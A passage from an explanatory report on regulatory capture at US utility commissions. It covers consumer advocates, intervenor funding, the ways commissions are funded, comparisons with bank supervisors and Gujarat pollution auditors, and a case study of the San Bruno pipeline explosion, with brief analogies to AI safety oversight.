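A public consumer advocate has a legal right to take part in rate cases, see the utility's filings and appeal to the courts. Fremeth and colleagues count 33 states that have created one by law since the early 1970s. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022), which also counts non-profit advocates, found only five states without any.

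Most public advocates must speak for customers in general, whose interests can conflict. Intervenor funding can pay for groups with a narrower concern, such as small businesses or households that struggle with their bills. NARUC found that 16 states had authorized such payments by 2021, but that intervenors were using the programs in only six. By July 2026 there were 13 active programs, according to Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*, a report from the Environmental Defense Fund and the energy group Gridworks. (The Environmental Defense Fund has itself claimed these payments in California.)

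Some of the other programs exist only on paper. Alaska's commission has received three requests since 1980 and denied them all. Colorado has had a law since 1996 but has never paid anyone under it.

### Allowed returns under a consumer advocate

*Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (Holburn and Spiller, 2002) provides an early estimate, based on electric rate cases from the 1980s. It found that advocates lowered allowed returns by 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points, according to a summary in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006).

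Fremeth and colleagues extended this work to 1,349 major rate cases involving 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. They gave each state its own baseline, so their estimate depends on how returns changed when a state created an advocate.

Fremeth and colleagues also had to account for utilities usually choosing when to file. A utility that expects a hostile hearing may wait until it has a strong argument for a high return. The cases that go ahead would then make the advocate look less effective than it is. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each utility was to have a rate case in a given year, and used the result to adjust their estimate of returns. An advocate lowered that likelihood by 14 percentage points, which is a large drop given that the average was 28%.

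After this adjustment, returns were about 0.45 points lower with an advocate, compared with 0.33 points before it. The average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, so the saving was:

0.45% × $1.75 billion ≈ $7.9 million a year

Spread over all customers, that saving is only $6.12 a year per household, but the total from one average utility would pay for a typical advocate's office several times over.

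The drop in rate cases is harder to interpret, because a delay keeps prices down when costs are rising but lets the utility keep charging the old price when costs are falling. FirstEnergy wanted to avoid a rate case because it expected to lose revenue.

The 0.45-point figure is rough. Twelve of the states created their advocates between 1981 and 1984, so the data include only a few years before those advocates existed. Allowed returns then fell across the country as interest rates came down. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for interest rates but report no separate control for each year, so their estimate may include part of the national decline.

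The dates are uncertain too. Fremeth and colleagues date New Hampshire's advocate to 1981, but Holburn and Vanden Bergh date it to 1987. Oregon's advocate, which the earlier paper dates to 1985, is missing from the later list. Errors like these matter when the estimate compares outcomes before and after each office opened.

The same model implies that electing commissioners lowers allowed returns by about 2.6 points. This supports Besley and Coate's view that elected commissioners favor consumers, but the size is hard to believe. It exceeds the 2.0-point standard deviation of all returns in the sample and depends on the few states that changed how they select commissioners.

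The evidence on spending is consistent with the evidence on returns. Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite a 1989 study by Glenn Woroch, which found that commissions disallowed more of the cost of nuclear plants when advocates were heavily involved. However, advocates may have focused on the worst projects, where commissions would have disallowed a lot anyway.

### Savings that come from other customers

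A commission also decides how to divide costs among households, shops and factories. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates shifted this division in favor of households. On average, households paid 1.38 times as much per kilowatt-hour as businesses. An advocate lowered that ratio by 0.12, which saved a household about $42 a year.

This is almost seven times the saving from lower returns, but businesses pay for it, not the utility, because the calculation holds the average price constant. A study of household bills alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how far an advocate restrains a utility.

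The $42 is also less certain than the $6.12, because data on the division of costs begin in 1990 and only three states created an advocate between then and 2007. Fremeth and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

### Why states created advocates when they did

States with strong consumer movements might both create advocates and have commissions that are tough on utilities. In that case, returns could be lower in states with advocates even if the advocates had no effect.

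Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied what led states to create consumer advocate offices, using data on 46 states from 1970 to 1995. A typical state had about a 2.6% chance of creating one in any year. The chance rose to about 11% when Democrats controlled the governorship and both houses of the legislature. It was also higher where oil, gas or nuclear fuel costs had risen sharply, where more people lived in cities, where industry used a larger share of the electricity, and where neighboring states already had an advocate. Whether voters elected the commission made no significant difference.

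Democrats were most likely to create a consumer advocate's office when they seemed likely to lose power. In states under full Democratic control, the estimated yearly chance of creating one ranged from 20% where the party's hold on government looked weakest to less than 1% where it looked strongest. Holburn and Vanden Bergh think insecure Democrats wanted to protect customers from the next government, which would need a new law to abolish the office. They knew of no state that had abolished one.

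This pattern makes reverse causation a serious concern, because rising fuel costs and Democratic control could also have led to tougher commissions. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for both but could not directly measure how angry customers were.

They tried to get around the problem by using the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. Ombudsmen take no part in rate cases, so they should not affect returns directly. With this method the estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. But a state that cares enough about its citizens' complaints to create an ombudsman may also appoint tougher utility commissioners, so the method does not rule out the explanation it was meant to exclude.

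The finding about insecure Democrats is more reassuring. If they created advocates shortly before losing power, the governments that followed were probably less sympathetic to customers. A friendlier political climate would then be a less likely explanation for the lower returns. Advocates probably reduce allowed returns, though perhaps by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

### How California pays intervenors

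California has the country's largest program for paying private intervenors. It grew out of a 1978 federal law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which encouraged states to pay groups that contributed to certain cases. California's commission adopted its own rules in 1980, and the legislature wrote the program into state law in 1984.

The state had also explored a voluntary alternative in which utilities would include fundraising appeals from customers' groups with their bills. The US Supreme Court ended that option in 1986, when it found that such inserts could violate a utility's right to free speech.

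Payment is available to customers, their authorized representatives, some local governments, and groups whose founding documents authorize them to represent households or small businesses. An individual must show that participating would cause financial hardship. A group must show that each member's stake is small compared with the cost of participating effectively. A $25 stake, like the household's in the hypothetical rate case, would easily meet that test.

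An intervenor must give notice that it intends to claim within 30 days of the conference that opens the case. It must then cover its own costs until the commission decides, and file its claim within 60 days of the decision. The claim must include timesheets and show that the intervenor made a "substantial contribution", meaning its work materially helped the commission reach its decision.

An administrative law judge reviews the claim and may reduce the hourly rates or the hours, or disallow work that duplicated another party's. After the commission approves an award, the utility has 30 days to pay it and recovers the money from customers within a year. There is no limit on what a group can receive in a case or in a year.

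The courts have enforced the contribution test more strictly than the commission has. In 2011 AT&T proposed to buy T-Mobile but withdrew before the commission ruled. The commission paid the intervenors anyway. In 2016 a state appeals court held that intervenors could be paid without a final decision, but only for contributions to specific orders or rulings. The commission then awarded nearly the same amounts again, and in 2018 the court criticized it for still not linking the awards to particular contributions.

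### The cost of waiting for an award

The California State Auditor's 2013 audit, *California Public Utilities Commission*, found that the commission had generally followed the law in making awards to intervenors, despite administrative weaknesses. Awards from 2008 through 2012 totaled $25.5 million, or about $5 million a year. By 2020 the commission was awarding $10 million to $15 million a year, according to NARUC.

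The commission's worst failing was delay. State law gives it 75 days to decide a claim, but it met that deadline for only 6% of claims in the years the auditor examined. It also had no formal procedure for checking intervenors' qualifications, as the San Diego Reader reported.

The delays continued after the audit. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), the program's largest recipient, told NARUC that it waited an average of 30 months to be paid. In September 2021 it had 35 claims pending, worth more than $5.3 million. TURN has built up a reserve to cover such waits. Groups without one may have to borrow at 9% or 10% interest, so they can lose money even if the commission pays their claims in full.

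The rules can also exclude people with unusual knowledge. In a case about the price of phone calls from prison, groups representing prisoners and their families knew things that TURN did not, but they could not claim payment because their bylaws lacked the required wording.

More states now promise intervenors money before a case begins. Michigan awards grants in advance, reimburses up to 85% of the budget as a group spends it, and pays the rest after a final report. This lowers the group's financial risk, but customers may pay for work that turns out to be of little use.

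The 1978 law also provided for an Office of Public Participation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sales and transmission between states. The law allowed the commission to pay intervenors on terms similar to California's. The commission did not open the office until 2021, and the office at first had no program for paying intervenors. Its staff could explain how to enter a case, but groups still had to pay for their own experts.

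### What the payments achieve

None of the studies of advocates isolates the effect of funding. Fremeth and colleagues recorded only whether a state had a law establishing an advocate. They did not measure the effect of the office's budget or of state payments to private intervenors. An advocate also has legal rights and permanent staff, which a private group may not gain from a payment. The 0.45 points therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of California's program.

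The groups that receive the money make much larger claims. The head of one said the program had saved Californians billions of dollars, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *Auditor gives high marks to PUC consumer support program*.

Michigan publishes estimates of customer savings for individual cases. In one case, two groups received grants totaling $150,700, and the board that awards the grants credited both groups with the same $124 million saving. Taken literally, these figures mean that customers saved more than $800 for every dollar granted, which is as hard to believe as the estimated returns on utilities' donations.

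Such estimates have two main problems. Utilities may ask for more than they expect to get, so a cut in the request is not necessarily a saving. The groups also had help from Michigan's attorney general, who receives about $1.9 million a year to argue for customers and generally coordinates with the other intervenors. A better test would compare similar cases before and after a state began paying intervenors, including cases in which nobody applied for the money.

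### Critics who depend on the commission

In California, the commission decides whether to award money to the groups that criticize it. TURN receives about 80% of its income from these awards, and the auditor found other groups that relied on them for 90% or more. This dependence gives the groups a reason to avoid arguments the commission would dislike. TURN receives about 98% of what it claims, which could mean that its work is good or that it has learned which arguments the commission will accept.

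Wisconsin's experience suggests that the danger is real. Commissioners there decide the awards themselves, and advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that decisions on whether environmental groups represented the public interest had varied with the commissioners' politics.

Michigan avoids this problem by leaving the decision to a separate five-member board. The governor appoints its members, who cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups seeking grants. This seems better, although it makes the groups depend on the governor's appointees instead.

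Funded groups may also become insiders with their own interest in long, complicated cases. Some people told Westbrook and colleagues that a few intervenors join cases only for the money. The growth in California's awards is consistent with this, but NARUC attributes the rise in claims partly to more eligible cases and more intervenors per case. The contribution test discourages useless work, but it also favors experienced groups, which know how to document their work and can afford to wait.

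*Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* found that utilities that face more opposition in hearings give more to state politicians, so the legislature may also undo some of what customers gain before the commission.

An advocate for low prices will not necessarily advocate for safety. Arkansas law requires the state's consumer advocate to argue for holding rates to "the lowest reasonable level". An office with that duty has good reason to challenge unnecessary spending on pipes and power lines, but less reason to object when a utility spends too little. To get the same scrutiny of safety, a state would have to pay someone to look for neglected maintenance as well as inflated costs.

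## Who pays for the regulator

A commission also employs its own engineers and auditors to check a utility's claims, and in most states the utilities fund their salaries. No published study appears to have tested whether this funding changes what commissions decide, though it looks like an obvious route to capture. Research on bank supervisors and pollution auditors suggests that industry money does the most harm when a firm can choose its own inspector.

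### How commissions get their money

Most commissions get their money from assessments, which are compulsory charges on the companies they regulate. Byrnett and Shea list 21 states as examples in *Engagement between Public Utility Commissions and State Legislatures*. In a few others, including Georgia and Kentucky, the companies pay into the state's general fund and the state sets the commission's budget separately. A handful of states pay for the commission out of general taxes.

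The companies that pay an assessment don't usually decide how much the commission can spend. Washington State charges electric utilities 0.2% of nearly all their revenue, but the commission can't spend the money without an appropriation, according to the Washington State Legislature. In Maine, legislators decide what the commission may spend, and the assessment must raise that amount.

Customers ultimately pay, because rate cases build a utility's operating costs, including the assessment, into prices. Missouri recently switched its consumer advocate's funding from general taxes to an assessment. According to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2025), the office told state budget analysts that the effect on utilities would be "mostly insignificant" because they would pass the charge on to customers, as they already did with the commission's assessment. At most,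 a utility might have to absorb an increase until its next rate case.

### Missouri's budget for 2027

For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, Missouri's legislature let the commission spend $33.2 million, including staff benefits and office leases. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Motion to Establish Case and Enter Assessment Order* subtracts $3.0 million left over from the previous year and $0.8 million from a federal gas-safety program. Utilities had to pay the rest:

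Assessment = $33.2 million − $3.0 million − $0.8 million = $29.4 million

Under the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Assessment Order for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), each industry pays the cost of its own regulation plus a share of general expenses based on its revenue. Electric utilities owe $17.6 million, or 0.30% of their revenue in the state, and each pays in proportion to its size. A household with a $150 monthly electricity bill therefore contributes about $5.40 a year.

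Missouri law also caps the assessment, formerly at 0.315% of utilities' revenue. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *FY 2026 Assessment* lists costs of $38.5 million, but that cap limited the charge to $26.9 million, and the commission expected to spend only $26.4 million that year. The gap of about $12 million between listed costs and expected spending doesn't measure how much work went undone, because agencies often leave part of an appropriation unspent, for example when they can't fill jobs. But the cap did prevent the commission from raising the full $38.5 million.

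A cap of this kind also ties the regulator's income to the industry's. While the cap was binding, a rate increase that brought utilities another $100 million a year would have let the commission collect $315,000 more. The incentive is small, and the legislature still had to approve the spending, but a cap set in dollars would have avoided the incentive.

In 2025 legislators raised the limit to 0.45% for most utilities and set a separate limit of 0.25% for telephone companies, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *SS#2 SB 4*. Based on the latest revenue figures, the new limits would allow the commission to collect about $38.8 million, far more than it is collecting now.

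The same law lets electric utilities charge customers for new gas-fired power plants before they are finished. The commission's chair, Kayla Hahn, testified in favor of such charges, according to *Kehoe signs law likely to increase utility profits*, an article by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group. KCUR's *Missouri governor signs major utility law* (2025) reports that critics warned the law would raise bills.

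There is an innocent explanation for putting the two together. The law created new work, and state analysts estimated that the commission would need 23 more staff to do it. A commissioner could also sincerely believe that paying for a plant earlier is cheaper in the long run. Still, a commission that wants a larger budget has to ask a legislature that utilities also lobby.

### Four questions about funding

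"Industry funding" runs together four questions that can have different answers:

- **Who pays?** In Missouri the utilities write the checks, but their customers bear the cost.
- **Who sets the amount?** Missouri's legislature does, through the appropriation and the cap.
- **Can a firm stop paying by leaving?** A utility can't move its wires to another state, so it has no other commission to choose.
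- **Is the budget enough?** The answer depends on how much work the commission has and how many experts it can hire.

Legislators friendly to the industry can cut a regulator's budget whether the money comes from taxpayers or utilities. In 1941 the political scientist Robert Cushman suggested that legislatures kept some commissions small because they did not want aggressive enforcement, and could defend the small budgets as a saving for taxpayers.

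An assessment can give the regulator some protection, because the money doesn't compete with schools and roads. Missouri's consumer advocate expected to raise between $2 million and about $4.5 million under its new arrangement, though it would have to pay for its own office space and staff benefits. The new arrangement had saved the general budget at most $1.2 million.

### Staff and budgets at utility commissions

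Research on funding sources is lacking partly because the data make comparison difficult. So many states use assessments that few are left to compare them with, and a state that changed its method might have changed other rules at the same time. Researchers could do a small study of Missouri's change, comparing how often the consumer advocate takes part in cases, and what it wins, before and after.

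Several studies have looked instead at commissions' resources. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *8,126 Staff* counted 8,126 employees at 51 commissions, an average of about 160 each.

Zearfoss (1998), in *The Structure of State Utility Commissions and Protection of the Captive Ratepayer*, reports that Berry (1979), in *Utility Regulation in the States*, found that more professional commissions were more likely to design rates that favored captive customers (those with no other supplier), particularly the very poor.

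William Gormley's 1983 book *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation* suggests how staff could have this effect. He found that commissioners were more responsive to their own staff than to government consumer advocates, possibly because commissioners often appoint the senior staff themselves. He also thought that the mix of professions on a staff mattered more than its size. An economist and an engineer can find different faults in the same proposal, so a commission might gain more from hiring one of each than from hiring two accountants.

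Zearfoss ran a separate test on 38 decisions by commissions in 34 states and the District of Columbia between 1987 and 1994. Each decision gave local telephone companies more freedom over prices or profits. Commissions could attach safeguards, such as a rate freeze, service standards backed by fines, or a date for review. Commissions with more resources and more professional staff attached stronger safeguards.

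The result is fragile because it rests on only 38 decisions, which many things could have influenced. A state whose politicians care about customers may both fund its commission well and appoint protective commissioners, in which case politics would explain what looks like an effect of the budget. A formal safeguard may also not have helped anyone in practice. The two studies make it plausible that staff and money matter, but neither tests whether the source of the money matters.

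### Bank supervisors who live on fees

American banks provide a better comparison because, unlike utilities, they can choose their supervisor. A bank can operate under a national charter and pay fees to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or operate under a state charter and pay its state. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014), a working paper, examines how such funding affects bank supervisors.

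A study designed for another purpose also bears on the question. State supervisors take turns with the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in examining many of the same state-chartered banks. In the mid-2000s, the state supervisor was funded partly by fees from these banks and would lose a bank's fees if that bank switched to a national charter. Neither federal agency charged the banks for supervision.

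*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave to the same banks. The two take turns examining each bank on a schedule set by law, so a bank can't arrange for the more lenient supervisor to examine it in a bad year. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*.

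The design shows convincingly that the supervisors behaved differently, but not that fees were the reason. State officials may worry more about harm to the local economy if a bank fails or stops lending. They may also have fewer or less experienced examiners. Lower ratings also aren't always more accurate.

The Office of Thrift Supervision is the usual warning about regulators funded by the firms they supervise. Congress created the federal agency in 1989 to supervise thrifts, savings banks that mainly make home loans, and their fees funded it. Banks could join or leave its supervision by changing their charters. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved to it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2007. Two large thrifts supervised by the thrift agency, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

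An agency that loses income when banks leave has a clear reason to be lenient, and critics accused this one of using leniency to compete for banks. But its banks specialized in mortgages, so a housing crash would have hit them hard under any supervisor. The OCC also relied on fees from banks that could leave, and Congress kept it. The episode illustrates the danger well, but we can't tell from it how much of the damage the fees caused.

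The way a supervisor sets its fees can offset some of the pressure. The OCC charges banks according to their assets and adds a surcharge for those in poor condition, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hikes Assessment Rates for Large Banks*. A bank rated 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) pays an extra 50% on the fee for its first $40 billion of assets, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays an extra 100%. If a bank's basic fee is $1 million, lowering its rating from 2 to 4 brings the OCC another $1 million, so the OCC gains money by finding problems as long as the bank doesn't respond by leaving the OCC's supervision.

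Research on banks also bears on whether a regulator's budget is large enough. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the field, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) concluded that more intensive supervision makes banks take less risk, with little effect on their profits. They found mixed evidence on whether supervisors' incentives, such as career hopes, affect results, and thought that capture might not play a large role in the United States and Europe. Both worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, so their judgment about capture is not disinterested.

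Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate what extra supervision achieves. They found that supervision significantly affected how risky banks were, and that supervisors' time was scarce around the financial crisis. These estimates come from a model, not an experiment, but they suggest that a supervisor can fail for lack of staff even if nobody has influenced it.

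### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The only experiment on these questions took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer, much as a bank supervisor could lose a bank.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for some plants and left it in place for others. For two years, plants in the treatment group could not choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, and designed the scheme to give them a reason to report accurately.

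Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the rules. The plants then cut their pollution, which matters most because better reports would have been of little use if the plants had ignored them.

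Since the researchers decided which plants got the new system, the improvement can't be due to cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors. But the treatment changed several things at once, including who chose the auditor, where the money came from and what the auditor gained by being accurate. The experiment shows that these changes worked in combination, but not whether a common pool would have helped if plants had still picked their own auditors, or whether assigning auditors at random would have been enough by itself.

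The auditors were also private businesses competing for customers, unlike a utility commission. They are more like a private evaluator hired by an AI developer than like a government regulator.

### When industry money is a problem

Of the four questions, the one with the best evidence is whether a firm can choose its inspector or switch to another. When the Gujarat experiment changed how inspectors were chosen, their reports became more honest. The bank comparison is consistent with the same explanation, but also with others. The evidence that budgets matter is less direct, but the findings for telephone companies and banks agree.

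Who pays is much less of a concern. Utility assessments already resemble Gujarat's common pool, since every company has to contribute and none can choose another commission. A utility that dislikes a decision can't punish the commission by withholding its share.

It can, however, ask legislators to do so. Nobody seems to have measured how often that works. Who sets the amount is still the least studied of the four questions, though it may well be the most important one for a utility that can't leave. Legislators could limit the danger by setting the assessment for several years at a time, so that a commission wouldn't have to seek a new budget soon after an unpopular decision.

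Customers have little to gain from a smaller budget for the regulator. If Missouri halved its assessment, the household with the $150 monthly bill would save about $2.70 a year. In the invented rate case, one extra percentage point on the utility's return cost each customer $25.

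## The San Bruno explosion and California's commission as a safety regulator

Most studies of commissions measure prices, but many commissions also enforce safety rules, which is closer to what AI safety institutes do. On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's biggest utility, exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. The California Public Utilities Commission had audited PG&E's pipeline safety program twice and missed most of its problems. Emails released from 2014 on revealed improper private contacts between PG&E and the commission's leaders. There is little evidence, however, that PG&E's influence caused the weak inspections.

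### A bad weld and a wrong record

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, traced the explosion to work that PG&E did in 1956. According to *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), PG&E moved part of a pipeline called Line 132 and installed six short lengths of pipe, including one with a seam that was only partly welded. The defect would have been visible during installation. It grew over the next 54 years, until poorly planned electrical work at a PG&E terminal raised the pressure and the pipe burst.

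The fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because mechanics had to close valves by hand. The dead included Jacqueline Greig, who had worked at the commission for 21 years, and her 13-year-old daughter, Janessa.

A pressure test, which fills a pipe with water at well above its normal operating pressure, would probably have exposed the flaw in the weld. California began requiring these tests for new pipelines in built-up areas in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970, but both exempted pipes already in the ground. The test pressure for Line 132 would have been 600 pounds per square inch, far higher than the pressure of about 386 at which the pipe burst.

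PG&E's records also listed the pipe as seamless, which hid the danger. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the federal pipeline regulator describes how PG&E avoided seam inspections that it might otherwise have had to make. Federal rules let a company treat manufacturing defects as stable if it kept the pressure below the highest level of the previous five years, so PG&E deliberately raised the pressure on Line 132 in 2003 and 2008 to keep that level high. A federal official testified that the rule was not meant to be used this way.

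The NTSB called the explosion an "organizational accident", meaning that it resulted from how PG&E managed its pipelines rather than from any one person's mistake. Some of the same failings had contributed to PG&E accidents in 1981 and 2008.

### Two audits that missed almost everything

The commission audited PG&E's pipeline safety program in 2005, with federal help, and again in 2010. According to the NTSB, the auditors missed almost all of the problems that its own investigation found, although many should have been easy to detect. The auditors concentrated on paper records and plans, and only spot-checked PG&E's pipeline database.

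They did find one important problem in 2005. PG&E had no process for deciding where to install automatic or remote-controlled shutoff valves. PG&E responded with a memo concluding that such valves would do little for safety. The commission either did not check the memo or missed the flaws in its reasoning. A PG&E manager later acknowledged that remote-controlled valves could have isolated the break about an hour sooner.

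The commission had few gas-safety staff. The Independent Review Panel (2011), a group of experts who reported at the commission's request, counted 18 gas-safety posts, two of them vacant. The staff oversaw about 11,000 miles of transmission pipeline and more than 3,200 small gas systems, mostly in mobile home parks. State law required them to inspect every small system at least once every five years. In 2008 they spent 43% of their inspection days on small systems and 17% on transmission pipelines.

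More than 80% of the commission's money came from fees on customers' bills, so in principle it could have raised the fees as its work grew. But the governor's finance director controlled its budget, and the number of safety staff stayed about the same.

Enforcement was also weak. The commission's staff could penalize a utility for billing errors, but they had to ask the commissioners to open a formal investigation in order to fine a large gas company for a safety violation. The commission had opened one in only two pipeline safety cases, including San Bruno. The state fire marshal's staff, who oversaw petroleum pipelines, could impose penalties of up to $500,000 themselves.

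### The emails about a judge

In September 2014 PG&E disclosed emails in which its vice president for regulatory relations, Brian Cherry, had tried to influence which judge would hear one of its cases. The case concerned how much customers would pay toward billions of dollars of pipeline work after San Bruno, according to Consumer Federation of California's *Shakeup at PG&E, State Agency over 'Inappropriate' Talks*. Cherry had written that January to Mike Florio, a commissioner, and to the chief of staff of Michael Peevey, the commission's president. Florio agreed that PG&E "really couldn't do any worse" than one of the judges. The chief of staff repeatedly said the judge Cherry wanted was too busy, but the commission eventually assigned that judge to the case.

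Cherry and two other PG&E executives lost their jobs, and Peevey's chief of staff lost that position. Peevey announced in October that he would not seek reappointment, Utility Dive reported.

PG&E had found about 20 such emails in a review of 65,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014). The customer group TURN objected that PG&E could choose which emails to release, KSL reported. The city of San Bruno asked for the rest, and a commission judge ordered PG&E to hand over its messages with the agency from 2010 to 2014, according to SFBay. KQED reported that state investigators also searched the homes of Peevey and Cherry, which shows that the investigators suspected crimes but does not prove that anyone committed one.

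Private contacts were not always illegal. Mason (2017), in *Decision on Joint Motion of the City of San Bruno*, a proposed decision by a commission judge, sets out the rules at the time:

- **Policy cases:** anyone could talk to commissioners privately, and nobody had to report it.
- **Rate cases:** a company could meet a commissioner alone if it gave the other parties three days' notice and they had the same opportunity. It had to report the conversation within three working days.
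- **Enforcement cases:** private contacts about the substance of the case were forbidden.

The rules also forbade lobbying over the choice of judge. PG&E admitted that it broke the rules on private contacts multiple times between 2010 and 2014. On December 31, 2012, for example, Cherry met Peevey and discussed topics including a gas settlement and PG&E's return on equity. The commission was investigating PG&E over the explosion at the time.

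### Fines and new rules

In November 2014 the commission fined PG&E about $1 million for the emails about the judge. It also banned the company for a year from meeting individually with decision-makers in rate-setting cases, and decided that shareholders might have to bear up to $400 million in costs. Peevey and Florio did not vote.

On April 9, 2015, the commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion for the pipeline violations, about as much as the company had earned in 2014. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* divides this into $850 million for safety improvements, $400 million in credits to gas customers, a $300 million fine, and about $50 million for other safety measures. The total was $200 million more than the commission's judges had proposed, according to the commission's announcement (CPUC 2015). The commission's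 new president, Michael Picker, said that the commission itself had "failed to keep vigilant", Courthouse News reported.

A separate case covered the other private contacts. In March 2017 PG&E agreed to an $86.5 million settlement with the cities of San Bruno and San Carlos, TURN, the state's ratepayer advocate and the commission's safety staff. It included a fine of only $1 million to the state. Mason wrote that PG&E's conduct had "tainted the Commission's regulatory process" and proposed raising that fine to $12 million, which brought the total to:

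$63.5 million + $10 million + $6 million + $6 million + $12 million = $97.5 million

The first two sums were revenue that PG&E gave up, and the next two went to the cities. The commission approved the penalty on April 26, 2018 (Associated Press, 2018). It left the case open because more emails had come to light (RTO Insider, *CPUC Approves $98M PG&E Ex Parte Settlement*).

By then the legislature had passed Senate Bill 215, a 2016 law that revised the restrictions on private contacts starting in January 2017, but it did not apply to what PG&E had already done.

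### Was the safety regulator captured?

Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a clear public interest. That interest is easier to define here than in a rate case because state and federal law already required companies to operate pipelines safely. The commission also fairly clearly departed from it in the industry's favor, by exempting old pipes from testing and seldom punishing violations, which saved PG&E money.

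The evidence that PG&E's influence was the cause is much weaker. Most of the contacts PG&E admitted came after the explosion, and the main ones were about money or the choice of judge. The earliest that Mason dates, on May 30, 2010, was before the explosion but concerned a rate case, a wind farm and other matters unrelated to pipeline inspections. The exemption for old pipes dates from 1961, and federal regulators later adopted a similar one for the whole country.

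The review panel found that utilities had encouraged the commission's habit of checking boxes, because it made regulation more predictable for them. This may be a kind of influence, but it is far from showing that PG&E deliberately weakened the inspections. The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, said that PG&E had "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight", according to ISHN, but PG&E could have done so without causing those weaknesses.

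Capture better describes the judge's assignment. PG&E acted deliberately, and the commission assigned the judge the company wanted. But the emails came out while the case was still open, so nobody can tell whether PG&E would have gained from the choice.

The most direct explanation for the failed inspections is that the commission trusted PG&E's records. More inspectors would not have been enough if they had checked the same paperwork, though the staff shortage probably increased the commission's reliance on it. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reports that, according to NTSB members, shrinking budgets had forced inspectors to depend on utilities' self-assessments.

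The commissioners whom the panel interviewed also acknowledged that they did not focus on safety unless a problem reached them. The NTSB warned that setting prices could conflict with enforcing safety rules, but climate policy may have been the bigger distraction. The California State Senate's *Slow Progress Toward Safety* (2013) quotes a commission employee who said that climate policy had dominated for ten years and that everything else "takes a back seat".

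### What the customers' advocates examined

California's governor appointed the commissioners, and the state had both a public ratepayer advocate and a program to pay private intervenors. Yet the review panel found that no party to PG&E's rate cases had devoted resources to checking whether the company's pipeline safety programs were appropriate. The parties knew that PG&E kept a list of its 100 riskiest stretches of pipe, but they did not check which ones it had fixed.

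PG&E told the panel that it received about 98% of what it requested for complying with safety rules. The other parties had not examined PG&E's plans and found them sound, despite the high figure. The figure makes it hard to blame the explosion on a commission that refused to fund safety.

Evidence from one state can't show that these features make no difference to safety. States with elected commissioners have more power interruptions, which weakly suggests that an elected commission might have done worse. Outside parties were also useful after the explosion, when San Bruno pressed for the emails and TURN helped negotiate the settlement. Before the explosion, however, parties paid to oppose a utility had done so mainly on price. The commission later had an Office of the Safety Advocate, which joined a settlement over PG&E's role in the 2017 and 2018 wildfires, according to YubaNet (2020).

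### Why weak oversight can look like success

In the years before the explosion, the federal pipeline regulator gave California's safety program scores in the mid to high 90s. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to California's governor calls this "a superior, if not outstanding, score". The scores were badly wrong, but the commission's accident record would not have made that obvious, because large pipeline explosions are so rare that good and bad regulators can have the same record for years.

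Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under good oversight and 5% under weak oversight. The chance of getting through ten years without one is:

Good oversight: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Weak oversight: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Ten years without a disaster is little evidence that oversight is good, even though the risk of a disaster is five times as high under weak oversight. Someone who at first thought good and weak oversight equally likely should still see a 40% chance that it is weak after those ten years (60 ÷ 150).

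The NTSB recommended tracking things that happen more often than major accidents, such as leaks per mile of pipe, errors corrected in a company's database, and the minutes it takes to respond to a leak. These measures would give earlier warning, but much of the data would come from the company. Few corrected errors could mean that the records are good or that nobody has checked them, so the regulator would still need to dig up some pipe and compare it with the records.

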